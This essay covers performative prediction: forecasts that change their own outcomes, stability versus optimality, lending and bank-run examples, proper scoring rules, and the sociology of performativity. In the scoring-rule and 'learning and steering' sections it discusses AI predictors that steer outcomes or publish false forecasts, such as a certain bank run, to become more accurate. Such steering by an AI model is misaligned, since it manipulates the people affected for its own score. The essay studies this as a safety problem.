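# Whether predictors that ignore their own influence can claim to be neutral

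## Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one whose use changes the outcome or population it is about. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a navigation app that reports a clear road can send enough drivers there to congest it. A weather forecast, by contrast, does not affect the weather. Sociologists and economists have written about performative predictions for about a century, and machine-learning researchers began studying them in earnest in 2020. By then, lenders, schools and websites were acting on the output of statistical models every day, and data about the people affected was being used to train the next models.

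Most training methods treat their data as a plain record of the world, even when the system's own predictions have influenced those data. If such a system's predictions settle, they fit a world it has helped to make, yet its makers may describe it as something that only predicts. At least one current design ignores this influence deliberately. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system whose training never rewards it for what its answers bring about. The aim is safety, since a predictor with no stake in outcomes should have no drive to manipulate them. Whether the system or its maker can also disclaim responsibility for those outcomes is a separate question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

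### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The best-known example is the sociologist Merton's parable of the fictional Last National Bank, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The bank is flourishing and solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is initially false but produces the behaviour that makes it true. He wrote of a "reign of error" because the prophet can then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start. By contrast, an astronomer's prediction of when Halley's comet will return does not affect the comet's path.

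Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks a bank run into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws their money. That withdrawal leads a second depositor to believe the same and withdraw too, and so on until the withdrawals cause the bank to fail. The belief counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy because the bank would have survived if the depositors had believed something else.

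Merton was mainly concerned with racial prejudice, where history shows what happened once people stopped acting on a prediction. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of the excluded workers, jobless after the First World War and barred from much other employment, then took jobs from employers facing strikes. Merton reported that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted Black workers.

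Biggs departs from Merton on a point that is important for statistical predictors. Merton requires the belief to be false at the outset, but sometimes there is no prior fact that could make it false. Suppose that police expect violence from an unruly crowd and attack it, and the crowd fights back. It makes little sense to ask whether the crowd was peaceable before anyone interacted with it, but we can say that it would have dispersed quietly if the police had held off. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality.

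A prediction can also bring about its own failure. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no probability the forecaster could publish would be right.

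The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that feedback of this sort made economic forecasting impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in a 1954 paper, and Herbert Simon gave the same reply in another paper that year, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes *p*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if *R*(*p*) = *p*. If *R* is continuous, its graph runs without a break from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where *R*(*p*) = *p*, at least once. The theorem does not apply to the Covid case because the policy makers' cut-off breaks the graph just where it would have crossed the diagonal. When the theorem does apply, it guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several.

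### Stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020 and gave the field its name, carried the idea over to machine learning. Their main device is the distribution map. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, the numbers that fix what it predicts. The distribution map *D* takes θ and returns *D*(θ), the distribution of data that the world produces once somebody deploys that model. (In textbook statistics *D*(θ) is the same for every θ.) A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures the model's error on a single data point *z*. Averaging that error over the data that the model itself produces gives the performative risk:

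$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The parameters enter this formula twice, once through the error and once through the data. Perdomo and colleagues defined two kinds of good model, which differ in what they do about the second entry. A model is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

and performatively optimal if

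$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. The first condition evaluates every candidate model on the same data distribution, *D*(θ<sub>PS</sub>), as though the same people would behave the same way whichever model was deployed. The second evaluates each candidate on the data that its own deployment would cause, so the population changes from one candidate to the next.

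A stable model is a fixed point of retraining. If a developer deploys it and then fits the best model to the resulting data, they get the same model again. The model and the state of the world it sustains together form a stable outcome, or equilibrium. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that stability is fairly easy to check because the developer already has the necessary data. Optimality is much harder to certify, since data gathered under one model generally don't show how another would perform after deployment. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data the developer collects don't contradict the model even though a better one may exist.

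Under favourable conditions, the distinction between stable and optimal models hardly matters. Let ε limit how far the data shift when θ changes by one unit, let γ measure how sharply the loss function curves, and let β measure how smooth it is. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. If the loss also does not vary too steeply with the data, every stable model lies close to every optimal one, so weak influence does little harm to ordinary retraining.

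When predictions influence outcomes strongly or abruptly, stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) observed in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, and there may be no stable model at all. Cut-offs are a common cause of abrupt influence. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, students just below the threshold graduate at a markedly different rate from those just above it, so a tiny change in a prediction can produce a large change in the outcome.

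### A lender with two correct predictions

Perdomo and colleagues open with the example of a bank whose model rates some loan applicants as risky. The bank charges those applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

A developer builds a predictor and publishes one figure, the default risk for a pool of similar borrowers. A lender, the deployer, charges a high interest rate if the published risk is above 0.3 and a low rate otherwise. The same borrowers would default 10% of the time at the low rate and 50% at the high rate.

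If the developer publishes 0.1, the lender charges the low rate, 10% of the borrowers default, and the prediction is correct. If the developer publishes 0.5, the lender charges the high rate, half of the borrowers default, and the prediction is again correct. Both predictions are stable, because refitting the model to the new repayment records produces the same figure. No other prediction is stable. For example, one round of retraining moves 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.35 to 0.5. In this example, the starting prediction determines which stable prediction the developer reaches, and it has nothing to do with how risky the borrowers were beforehand.

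To compare the two, score each prediction by squared error. Count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, subtract the prediction, square the result and average over the borrowers. If the true default rate is *q* and the prediction is *p*, the average comes to

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

When the prediction is correct, the second term is zero and only the first remains. It remains because, even with a correct rate for the pool, we still don't know which individuals will default. That uncertainty is greatest when *q* is one half. Scoring both predictions on both populations gives four numbers.

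| Prediction | Error if borrowers pay the low rate | Error if borrowers pay the high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A prediction is stable if it has the smallest error on the data it produces, so testing for stability means comparing errors within a column. Among borrowers at the low rate, 0.1 has the smaller error, and among borrowers at the high rate, 0.5 does, so both predictions are stable. Performative risk involves only the two combinations that can occur, 0.1 with the low rate and 0.5 with the high rate. Their errors are 0.09 and 0.25, so only 0.1 is optimal.

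A developer whose records all come from the high-rate world would see no sign of this, because on those records switching to 0.1 looks like a mistake that raises the error from 0.25 to 0.41. Not switching harms borrowers. Out of 1,000, 500 default in the high-rate stable outcome and 100 in the other, although both predictions are right.

In real lending, interest rates are only one channel through which predictions can affect outcomes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that customers may change their payment patterns once they know that a model tracks them, which spoils the correlations the model relied on. In the stylised market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), the interest rate changes who borrows. If safer borrowers are more sensitive to cost, a high rate drives them away and leaves a riskier pool for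 the next round of training. As in the simple case, the lender would see high predicted risk followed by high observed risk, even if no individual had become more likely to default.

### Learning and steering

Since performative risk depends on the model in two places, there are two ways to reduce it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separated them with a line of algebra. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, and write Risk(θ, *D*) for the average error of θ on data *D*. Then

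$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \left[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\right]$$

The first term is the error on the world as it stands, and reducing it is learning in the usual sense. The bracketed term is the change in error that comes from moving the population. Steering means lowering error by moving the population instead of learning more about it.

In the lending case, suppose a developer switches from publishing 0.5 to publishing 0.1. The first term worsens from 0.25 to 0.41. The bracket contributes 0.09 − 0.41, or −0.32, so the total falls to 0.09. The improvement comes entirely from steering, since the developer has made the borrowers easier to predict without learning anything more about them.

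These borrowers are better off, but the definition of performative risk doesn't include their welfare. A pool in which almost everybody defaulted would also be easy to predict. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) makes the general point that minimising performative risk over a human population means inducing people to behave in ways that are easy to classify, which may or may not be good for them. Hardt and colleagues give the commercial example of a video platform, which could reward creators for consistency so that each video's audience becomes more predictable, or recommend addictive material to increase viewing.

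Steering can also favour untrue predictions. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose odds drift towards whatever the model predicts. For example, the chance of heads might be 70% with no drift, and rise by one fifth of the amount by which the published prediction exceeds one half. A developer who publishes 0.70 will then see heads 74% of the time, retrain to 0.74, see 74.8%, and eventually approach the stable model, which predicts 0.75 and matches the chance of heads. The optimal model predicts about 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction moves the coin's odds further from even, which makes the coin easier to predict.

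Developers have a respectable reason to build predictors that ignore their own influence. If they score a system on the results of its own predictions, it can improve its score by exaggerating. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) adds that where several answers would each come true, such a system could in principle choose the one that gives it the lowest error. Training that holds the data fixed rewards neither behaviour, though whether the result is safer for the people concerned is a separate question.

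Ignoring a prediction's influence does not remove it. A developer who learns from the repayment records without trying to influence repayment can still settle on a predicted default rate of 0.5. Half of the borrowers then default, and further records of the same kind will keep confirming the figure. A developer who settled on 0.1 would be just as accurate, with 400 fewer defaults per thousand borrowers.

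## What the claim to be just predicting asserts

If a developer publishes a default risk of 0.5, and that prediction keeps interest rates so high that half of the borrowers default, the developer might tell critics that the model only predicts. Technology companies have long defended their products in similar terms. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way".

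"It only predicts" can mean that the predictor has no effect on the outcome, that it does not aim at any effect, that it reports only what the evidence supports, that it favours no outcome, or that its maker is not answerable for what happens. The claim about the maker is a moral or legal verdict, and the other four serve as its grounds. Written out as an argument, the defence goes like this:

1. Publishing the prediction does not change the outcome.
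2. The predictor does not aim to change the outcome.
3. The prediction reports only what the evidence supports.
4. The predictor favours no outcome over another.
5. A maker whose system meets these conditions is not answerable for the outcome.
6. Therefore the maker is not answerable.

If publishing the prediction changes nothing, the maker hardly needs the rest of the argument, because nobody blames a weather forecaster for rain. If publishing it does change the outcome, the maker needs a stronger version of premise 5, in which people aren't answerable for outcomes their system helped cause as long as the system had no aim, followed the evidence and took no side.

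### Where the argument can fail

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones. The claim to have no effect fails once people who can alter the outcome act on the prediction. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further and treats performativity as the basic condition of all applied machine learning. That is a fair description of systems that guide decisions about the people they describe, but it is too strong if it means that every prediction changes the outcome it predicts, since weather forecasts do not change the weather.

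The claim to have no aim fails if training rewards the predictor for its effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, for which steering events might be a good strategy.

A less obvious weakness of the claim to report only the evidence is that the evidence may not determine which prediction to announce. In an example from *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, a founder asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the AI announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1. A prediction of 0.8 or 0.9 would also come true. The evidence can show what would follow each announcement, but something else has to determine which one the AI makes, such as the value from which it began its search.

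Phillips-Brown finds a similar gap in web search. On this account, a system is neutral only if values other than its own aim play no role in its results, and a search engine's aim is relevance. But relevance has several dimensions. A detailed page on how hurricanes form may be more informative, while a short page on Hurricane Katrina covers a more prominent case, and relevance alone does not determine how to weigh the two. Correctness likewise does not settle the choice between 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing the answer with the lowest error would settle some cases, but that amounts to a preference for predictable people, which is a value other than correctness. The parallel is imperfect because an arbitrary starting point can also settle a predictor's answer, and a starting point is not a value. Such a predictor might pass Phillips-Brown's test even though its answer depended on something unrelated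 to the evidence.

The paper with the founder example separates three meanings of "unbiased" between outcomes. A rule is agency-neutral if it leaves the system nothing to choose, value-symmetric if it treats high and low probabilities alike, and even-handed if its answer includes every figure that would come true. A rule can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a rule says to start at 0.4 and retrain until the figure stops moving. The system then has no choice to make and no preference for failure, but in the founder's case it always ends at 0.1, the pessimistic outcome, and never reports 0.9.

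Careless drivers are answerable for collisions they did not intend, and the maker of a predictor may likewise be answerable for its effects, even if the system has no aim or preference. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself and calls it a "faulty shield". *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) adds that a predictor built only for accuracy can leave the people it makes predictions about worse off.

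### What aiming at stability secures

Retraining a model towards stability never gives it credit for changing the data. This establishes a limited version of the claim that the model has no aim, because it removes one reason for the model to influence the world. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that in Scientist AI, the research programme behind Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor can forecast the effects of an action but gains nothing in training by causing them.

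Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, make it possible to say exactly what this achieves. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what happens. Let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the average score for reporting probability *p* when the true probability is *q*. The rule is strictly proper if reporting the truth always scores better than reporting anything else:

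$$S(q,q) > S(p,q) \quad \text{for every } p \neq q$$

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that under some scoring rules, honesty is the only way to get the highest average score if predictions cannot affect outcomes. Squared error with its sign reversed is one such rule.

Now let the prediction affect the outcome, so that publishing *p* makes the true probability *R*(*p*). A stable prediction *p*\* has the highest score when *R*(*p*\*) is held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, the only report with the highest score against a fixed probability is that probability itself, so *p*\* must equal *R*(*p*\*). The converse follows in the same way. The stable predictions are therefore exactly those that match the outcome they induce. (This assumes that the predictor can report any probability. A model limited to simple formulas may be stable because it is the best of its kind, without matching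 anything exactly.)

A predictor that maximises its score chooses *p* to make *S*(*p*, *R*(*p*)) as high as possible, so it also takes account of how *R*(*p*) moves. With squared error, its average error works out as

$$p^2 + (1-2p)\,R(p)$$

At a prediction that comes true, this error changes with *p* at the rate (1 − 2*p*)*R*′(*p*), where *R*′ is the slope of *R*. The rate is zero only if *p* is one half or the prediction has no influence at that point. In every other case with *p* strictly between 0 and 1, the predictor can lower its error by making a slightly false prediction.

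Choosing a different scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, and every prediction strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible world in which only that prediction comes true and some other prediction scores better. They start with a world in which every prediction comes true, where some other prediction must score higher than the chosen one. They then pull all the outcomes towards the chosen prediction, just enough that it alone comes true but too little to cancel the other prediction's advantage. For yes-or-no events, they also devise rules that keep the best-scoring report as close to the truth as one likes, but these rules penalise errors at some probabilities enormously more than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to the truth.

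Their example of a bank run shows how much can depend on the difference. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance becomes

$$R(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Scoring four possible announcements by squared error gives the following results.

| Published chance of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Average error |
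|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A predictor that maximised its score would announce that a run was certain. The announcement would be false, but it would frighten enough readers to make the outcome very predictable. If a predictor trained for stability started from that announcement, runs would occur 94.6% of the time, and repeated retraining would lower its figure to 0.9. The newspaper's forecast would then be accurate, but the bank would still very probably fail, even though a forecast of 0.1 would have been just as accurate. Training for stability removes the reward for exaggerating but leaves *R*, and so the influence, unchanged. As in the lending case, the starting point helps to determine which accurate forecast the newspaper ends up publishing.

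The protection is also easy to lose. If a developer trains several versions of a model, deploys them and keeps the one with the best record, the choice favours versions that made people more predictable, even if no training step favoured them. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid choosing between saved versions of their predictor based on the effects of its answers. But they allow later training runs to include observations of those effects as ordinary data, so a series of runs could still amount to retraining on a world that earlier versions had changed. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, warn that a predictor might even influence outcomes to find a prediction that comes true. They conclude that the safest predictors would predict only things they cannot influence.

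### Causal and evidential reasoning

Oesterheld and colleagues compare the two objectives to two theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what the act would cause. Under evidential decision theory, the agent judges an act by what it should expect to be true given that it performs the act. The theories differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

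Suppose depositors have a leaked copy of the newspaper's AI. They use it in the morning to decide whether to withdraw, and the newspaper publishes its forecast in the afternoon. The forecast cannot cause the morning's withdrawals, but it is strong evidence about them, because the copy and the original make the same calculation. A causal reasoner treats the withdrawals as settled and looks for the forecast that fits them best. But its evidence about the withdrawals changes with each forecast it considers, so it can settle only on a forecast that it would still endorse after learning that it had chosen it. Philosophers call such a choice ratifiable, and here the ratifiable forecasts are the stable ones. An evidential reasoner picks the forecast that goes along with the best score, so it announces that a bank run is certain.

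Publishing the forecast in an ordinary newspaper, however, does cause withdrawals. A causal reasoner who knew this would account for the readers' reaction and also announce that a run was certain. Causal reasoning leads to stable predictions only if the predictor believes that its forecast does not cause the response, and that belief is false for a published forecast. Training on fixed data makes a model behave as though it held that belief, even if it can describe its influence accurately when asked. The model lacks an aim because its objective leaves out this influence, so the lack of an aim cannot be evidence that the influence is absent.

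### A weather forecaster, a pollster and a credit scorer

A weather forecaster who predicts rain can make all five claims. *R* is flat, so the stable prediction also maximises the score. The forecaster may be responsible for careless work, but not for the weather. Morgenstern drew the line between natural and social events, and the same forecaster can cross it by predicting how many people a hurricane will kill. That forecast may prompt an evacuation and so turn out too high.

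Suppose a pollster covers a two-way race in which one candidate would get 49.6% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Because of a bandwagon effect, she gains a fifth of a point for each point a poll puts her above 50%, and loses a fifth for each point below. (Simon studied such effects in his 1954 paper, along with the opposite effect, in which voters rally to the underdog.) An honest poll with an unlucky sample puts her at 52.5%, so she gains half a point and wins with 50.1%. The pollster predicted the winner correctly, but she would have lost without the poll.

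This pollster reported the evidence, favoured nobody and was not trying to bring about any result. The only false claim would be that the poll had no effect. It is harder to say whether the pollster should answer for the result, since the poll affected it through voters making up their own minds. The pollster also couldn't choose between true predictions, because only 49.5% would have come true. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post about the same research, accepts in a comment that the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" perhaps applies only when at least two figures would come true.

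The credit scorer is in a much weaker position. Every score sets an interest rate, so the system affects borrowers by design. Voters can ignore a poll, but a borrower who wants the loan has to pay the rate. A developer who trains for stability can still say truthfully that nothing in the training rewards the model for raising defaults. The claim to report only the evidence is also true in a narrow sense. The records show how often people default at the rates that scores set for them, but include nobody whose rate was set without a score. If the lender has charged everyone the high rate, the evidence supports the claim that half of these borrowers default at that rate, but not that they are bad risks.

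## The case from the sociology of performativity

Since the late 1990s, a group of sociologists has argued that in economic life, describing people is often also a way of acting on them. A developer who claims only to predict assumes that the two are separate. The sociologists took the term "performative" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for sentences that do something rather than report something. Saying "I apologise" is apologising, and saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet.

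Performative utterances work only in the right circumstances. A shipyard worker who shouts a name at a new liner, for example, has not named it. MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu (2007), in *Do Economists Make Markets?*, note that a sneer can spoil an apology, and that a medieval monarch could make someone an outlaw by decree only if enough people accepted the monarch's right to do so.

Forecasts are not performative in Austin's original sense, since nobody makes a bank fail just by saying that it will. Austin later came to think that every utterance performs some act, as Ortmann recounts in *Performative Paternalism* (2025). But when someone says that a door is open, the act is only to inform a listener, and the door is unaffected. A developer could accept Austin's later view and still claim only to predict.

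The French sociologist Michel Callon made a bolder claim in 1998, that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". Callon counted as economics any activity, academic or not, that aims to understand or equip markets. *Enacting the Social* (Law and Urry, 2002) describes one of Callon's cases, a strawberry market in rural France. A few buyers had dominated the market until a young civil servant trained in neoclassical economics reorganised it as an auction. The civil servant wrote rules for bidding, banned sales outside the auction, installed an electronic price display and arranged the building so that buyers and sellers couldn't see each other. Growers and dealers then had to behave much as textbook traders do. This case differs from forecasting, because the civil servant used a theory to design the market rather than to predict the price of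 strawberries.

### From use to self-fulfilment

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, broke Callon's claim into parts that researchers can check separately. The weakest is generic performativity, meaning only that people in the economy use some piece of economics. For example, economists brought game theory to the US radio spectrum auctions. Use alone proves little, and MacKenzie cites two critics who in effect suggest that the auctions would have turned out much the same without the theory.

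Effective performativity requires that using a theory makes a difference. For example, the efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices fully reflect the available information, so investors can beat the market only by luck. The hypothesis helped inspire index funds, which hold the shares in an index. These funds' trading now moves a share's price when the share joins or leaves the index.

In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a theory makes the economy more like the theory. Researchers testing the efficient-market hypothesis have often found price patterns that an investor could exploit. When they or traders close to them exploited the patterns, the patterns usually shrank or vanished, which made the hypothesis more accurate. In counterperformativity, using a theory makes it less accurate. A suspected case is portfolio insurance, a selling technique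 derived from option theory that may have deepened the stock market crash of October 1987.

These last two categories resemble Merton's self-fulfilling and suicidal prophecies, but MacKenzie avoided those terms for two reasons. "Prophecy" suggests that the effect works through belief, whereas a formula built into software or office routine can affect people who doubt it or have never heard of it. Merton's term also suggests that the belief was false or arbitrary, and MacKenzie denies that just any formula could have made itself true. If an algebra error had doubled the formula's option values, people trading on it would have lost money steadily while others profited from the mistake, so it could not have lasted.

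That restriction matters for predictors. Traders can profit from correcting a bad price, but a published default risk of 0.5 may go uncorrected, because somebody would first have to lend to the same borrowers at the low rate.

### Option prices before and after the formula

The best-known evidence for Barnesian performativity comes from options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, up to or on a given date, and a put option gives the right to sell. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what a call should cost, with important contributions from Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist. Let *S* be the share price, *K* the strike price, *T* the time left in years, *r* the interest rate on riskless loans and σ the share's volatility, meaning how much its price fluctuates. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution.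 For a share that pays no dividends, the value of a call that the holder can use only on its final day is

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

The formula is based on the idea that a trader who has sold a call can cancel the risk by holding the right number of shares and adjusting that number continuously. A position with no risk must earn the riskless interest rate, because otherwise someone could make a guaranteed profit without investing any money. The formula gives the only option price that rules out such a profit.

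Every quantity in the formula except σ is easy to look up. Traders can therefore work backwards from an option's market price to find σ, and they call this value the option's implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date have the same implied volatility, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argued in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* that the Black–Scholes formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to find mispriced options, not because it discovered patterns already in the prices. Early prices did differ from the formula's. Black and Scholes tested it on a broker's diaries from 1966 to 1969 and found that option sellers generally got favourable prices. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange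 opened on April 26, 1973, Mathew Gladstein, who worked for a securities firm, had theoretical prices from Scholes and Merton ready. He recalled that calls that day were perhaps 30–40% too expensive by the formula. He telephoned Scholes to say that the model was a joke, and when Scholes replied that it was right, Gladstein asked for more money to trade with.

Others soon had the formula too. Black sold printed sheets of option values, at $300 a month for 100 stocks in 1975, and floor traders rolled them up so they could check a price at a glance. According to the SEC Historical Society, the exchange adopted Black-Scholes for computerised price reporting that year. The economist Mark Rubinstein then tested the formula on Chicago prices from August 1976 to August 1978. He compared options on the same stock with different strike prices and found typical deviations of about 2%. For options on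 stock indexes in the 1980s, typical deviations were about 1%.

MacKenzie and colleagues explain the close fit partly by a strategy called spreading, which Black's sheets came with instructions for. A trader bought an option that was cheap relative to the formula and sold a more expensive one on the same stock. These trades would tend to raise the low points on the graph of implied volatility and lower the high ones, flattening the line that Rubinstein was testing. Competition also meant that sellers who thought the formula's values were too low had to lower their prices towards them or lose business to sellers who trusted the formula.

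The 30–40% and 2% figures measure different things, so they don't show that mispricing fell from one to the other. Gladstein compared the level of prices with the formula. Rubinstein chose whatever volatility made the formula fit best, then checked whether options on the same stock were priced consistently with one another. If traders had overestimated a stock's volatility, all its options could have been too expensive and still have passed this test. Traders also didn't follow the formula exactly. In *All That's Wrong with the Black-Scholes Model*, from a February newsletter, Black (1976) wrote that an option's calculated value rarely equalled its market price. MacKenzie and colleagues call the evidence for the effect of the formula's growing use circumstantial.

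The fit ended with the crash of October 19, 1987. The Standard and Poor's 500 index fell by about 20% that day, and futures on the index, which should have moved in step with it, fell by 29%. Portfolio insurers had been using option theory to imitate a put option by selling futures as prices dropped. The theory assumed that such trades do not move prices, but that day many insurers were selling into a collapsing market. If they made the collapse worse, people using the theory helped to cause an event that was all but impossible under the theory. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall the insurers caused.

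After the 1987 crash, index options that pay out in a steep fall became more expensive than the Black-Scholes formula implied, a pattern known as the volatility skew. The formula had not changed between 1986 and 1988, but people had become willing to pay more for protection against a crash. Traders still use the method behind the formula, but MacKenzie regards the original model's Barnesian phase as over.

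### Whether the formula was responsible

The formula and the exchange both appeared in 1973, so comparing prices before and after that year cannot separate their effects. In *Option markets and implied volatility*, Mixon (2009) instead used option quotations that New York brokers published for roughly a dozen stocks between 1873 and 1875. He compared them with modern prices on seven points, such as whether implied volatility exceeds the stocks' actual volatility, and found the same patterns in both periods. Traders were therefore pricing options in broadly the same way long before they had the formula.

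However, the level of prices had changed. For a stock with an actual volatility of 30%, Mixon estimates that implied volatility was 54% in the 1870s and 36% on a modern exchange. The gap narrowed as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so Mixon attributes most of the change to the exchange and a smaller part to the formula.

The cost of an option with a strike price close to the share price is roughly proportional to implied volatility, so Mixon's estimates correspond to an excess of about 80% in the 1870s and 20% now. Gladstein's 30–40% falls in between. This would fit a history in which the exchange removed much of the excess and users of the formula removed some of the rest, although one trader's memory of one day is weak evidence for it.

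Mixon's results are less damaging to the argument about the flat line. Mixon found a volatility skew in the 1870s and again in 2001–2004, but the nearly flat graphs come from the years between, when traders were using Black's sheets to look for departures from flatness. Even for those years the evidence is mixed, since Rubinstein also found some slope in the 1970s prices, and its direction changed over time.

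A related doubt is that material interests produced the outcome and theory was only an excuse. The exchange's founders needed to persuade regulators that options were not gambling. Burton Rissman, a former counsel to the exchange, thought that Black-Scholes settled that issue. A sceptic can answer that people with so much money at stake would have found another argument, and nobody can rerun the 1970s to check. MacKenzie and colleagues accept that one must always ask whether an appeal to economics produced the outcome or merely accompanied it.

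Traders' desire to make money gave them a reason to use some guide to prices, but it does not explain why so many chose this formula. By 1979 four advisory services were selling option values that they had worked out from past price patterns instead. MacKenzie and colleagues attribute the formula's success to its academic prestige, simplicity and public availability. The traders' interests and the formula both seem to have been necessary for what happened on the trading floor.

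### From making realities to "no innocence"

Law and Urry extend the argument from economics to social research methods in general. They start from the uncontroversial point that methods have effects. When investigators mapped London's cholera cases in 1854, they found a cluster around a water pump in Broad Street. The discovery caused a scandal about the city's water, but the cholera would have been in the water even if nobody had drawn the map.

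Law and Urry also make the stronger claim that a method can help create the thing it discovers. Citing Thomas Osborne and Nikolas Rose, they give the example of public opinion, which in many ways did not exist before researchers began surveying representative samples in the 1930s. The surveys measured opinions and also helped produce people who thought of themselves as having opinions to report. Law and Urry consider public opinion both real and made by people. They don't think researchers can create whatever they like, because most alternatives are hard to bring about.

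If methods help to make realities, researchers cannot claim to leave the world as they found it. Law and Urry call this "no innocence", following the theorist Donna Haraway. They argue that researchers should therefore ask which realities they want to strengthen and which to weaken. Ortmann quotes the version published in 2004, where Law and Urry write more sharply that a social science which conceals its performativity from itself is "pretending to an innocence that it cannot have".

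With a predictor trained on fixed data, any pretence is the developer's, in presenting the result as though the influence were absent.

The word "innocence" can mean having no effect or deserving no blame, and the argument applies only to the first meaning. The pollster whose honest but unlucky poll swung an election had an effect, but it would be odd to blame them for sampling error. Law and Urry also write as if everything were performative, which is true only in a weak sense. Ortmann points out that theories of nuclear fission changed the world by making bombs possible, but did not change how atoms split. Only some theories and predictions change what they describe in a way that affects how well they fit it.

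The question of which reality to make therefore matters in practice when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts and more than one outcome is possible. Both conditions hold in the lending case, but not in the pollster's.

### Causing and constituting

The philosopher Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that the sociologists have misused Austin's word. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise rather than causing one. Austin similarly distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from what the speaker brings about by saying it. In saying "I would shoot you", a speaker makes a threat, which is complete once the words are spoken. By saying it, the speaker may also alarm the person threatened.

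On this account, Black and Scholes's formula moved option prices because people read it, programmed it and traded on it. Publishing it did not constitute those prices. Theories do not shape the economy, Mäki writes: "People do." Mäki adds that by the sociologists' definitions, physics ought to "perform" bridges. Putting every link between theory and world into "one big box" hides the cases where words do constitute something, such as the contracts traders make by saying "done".

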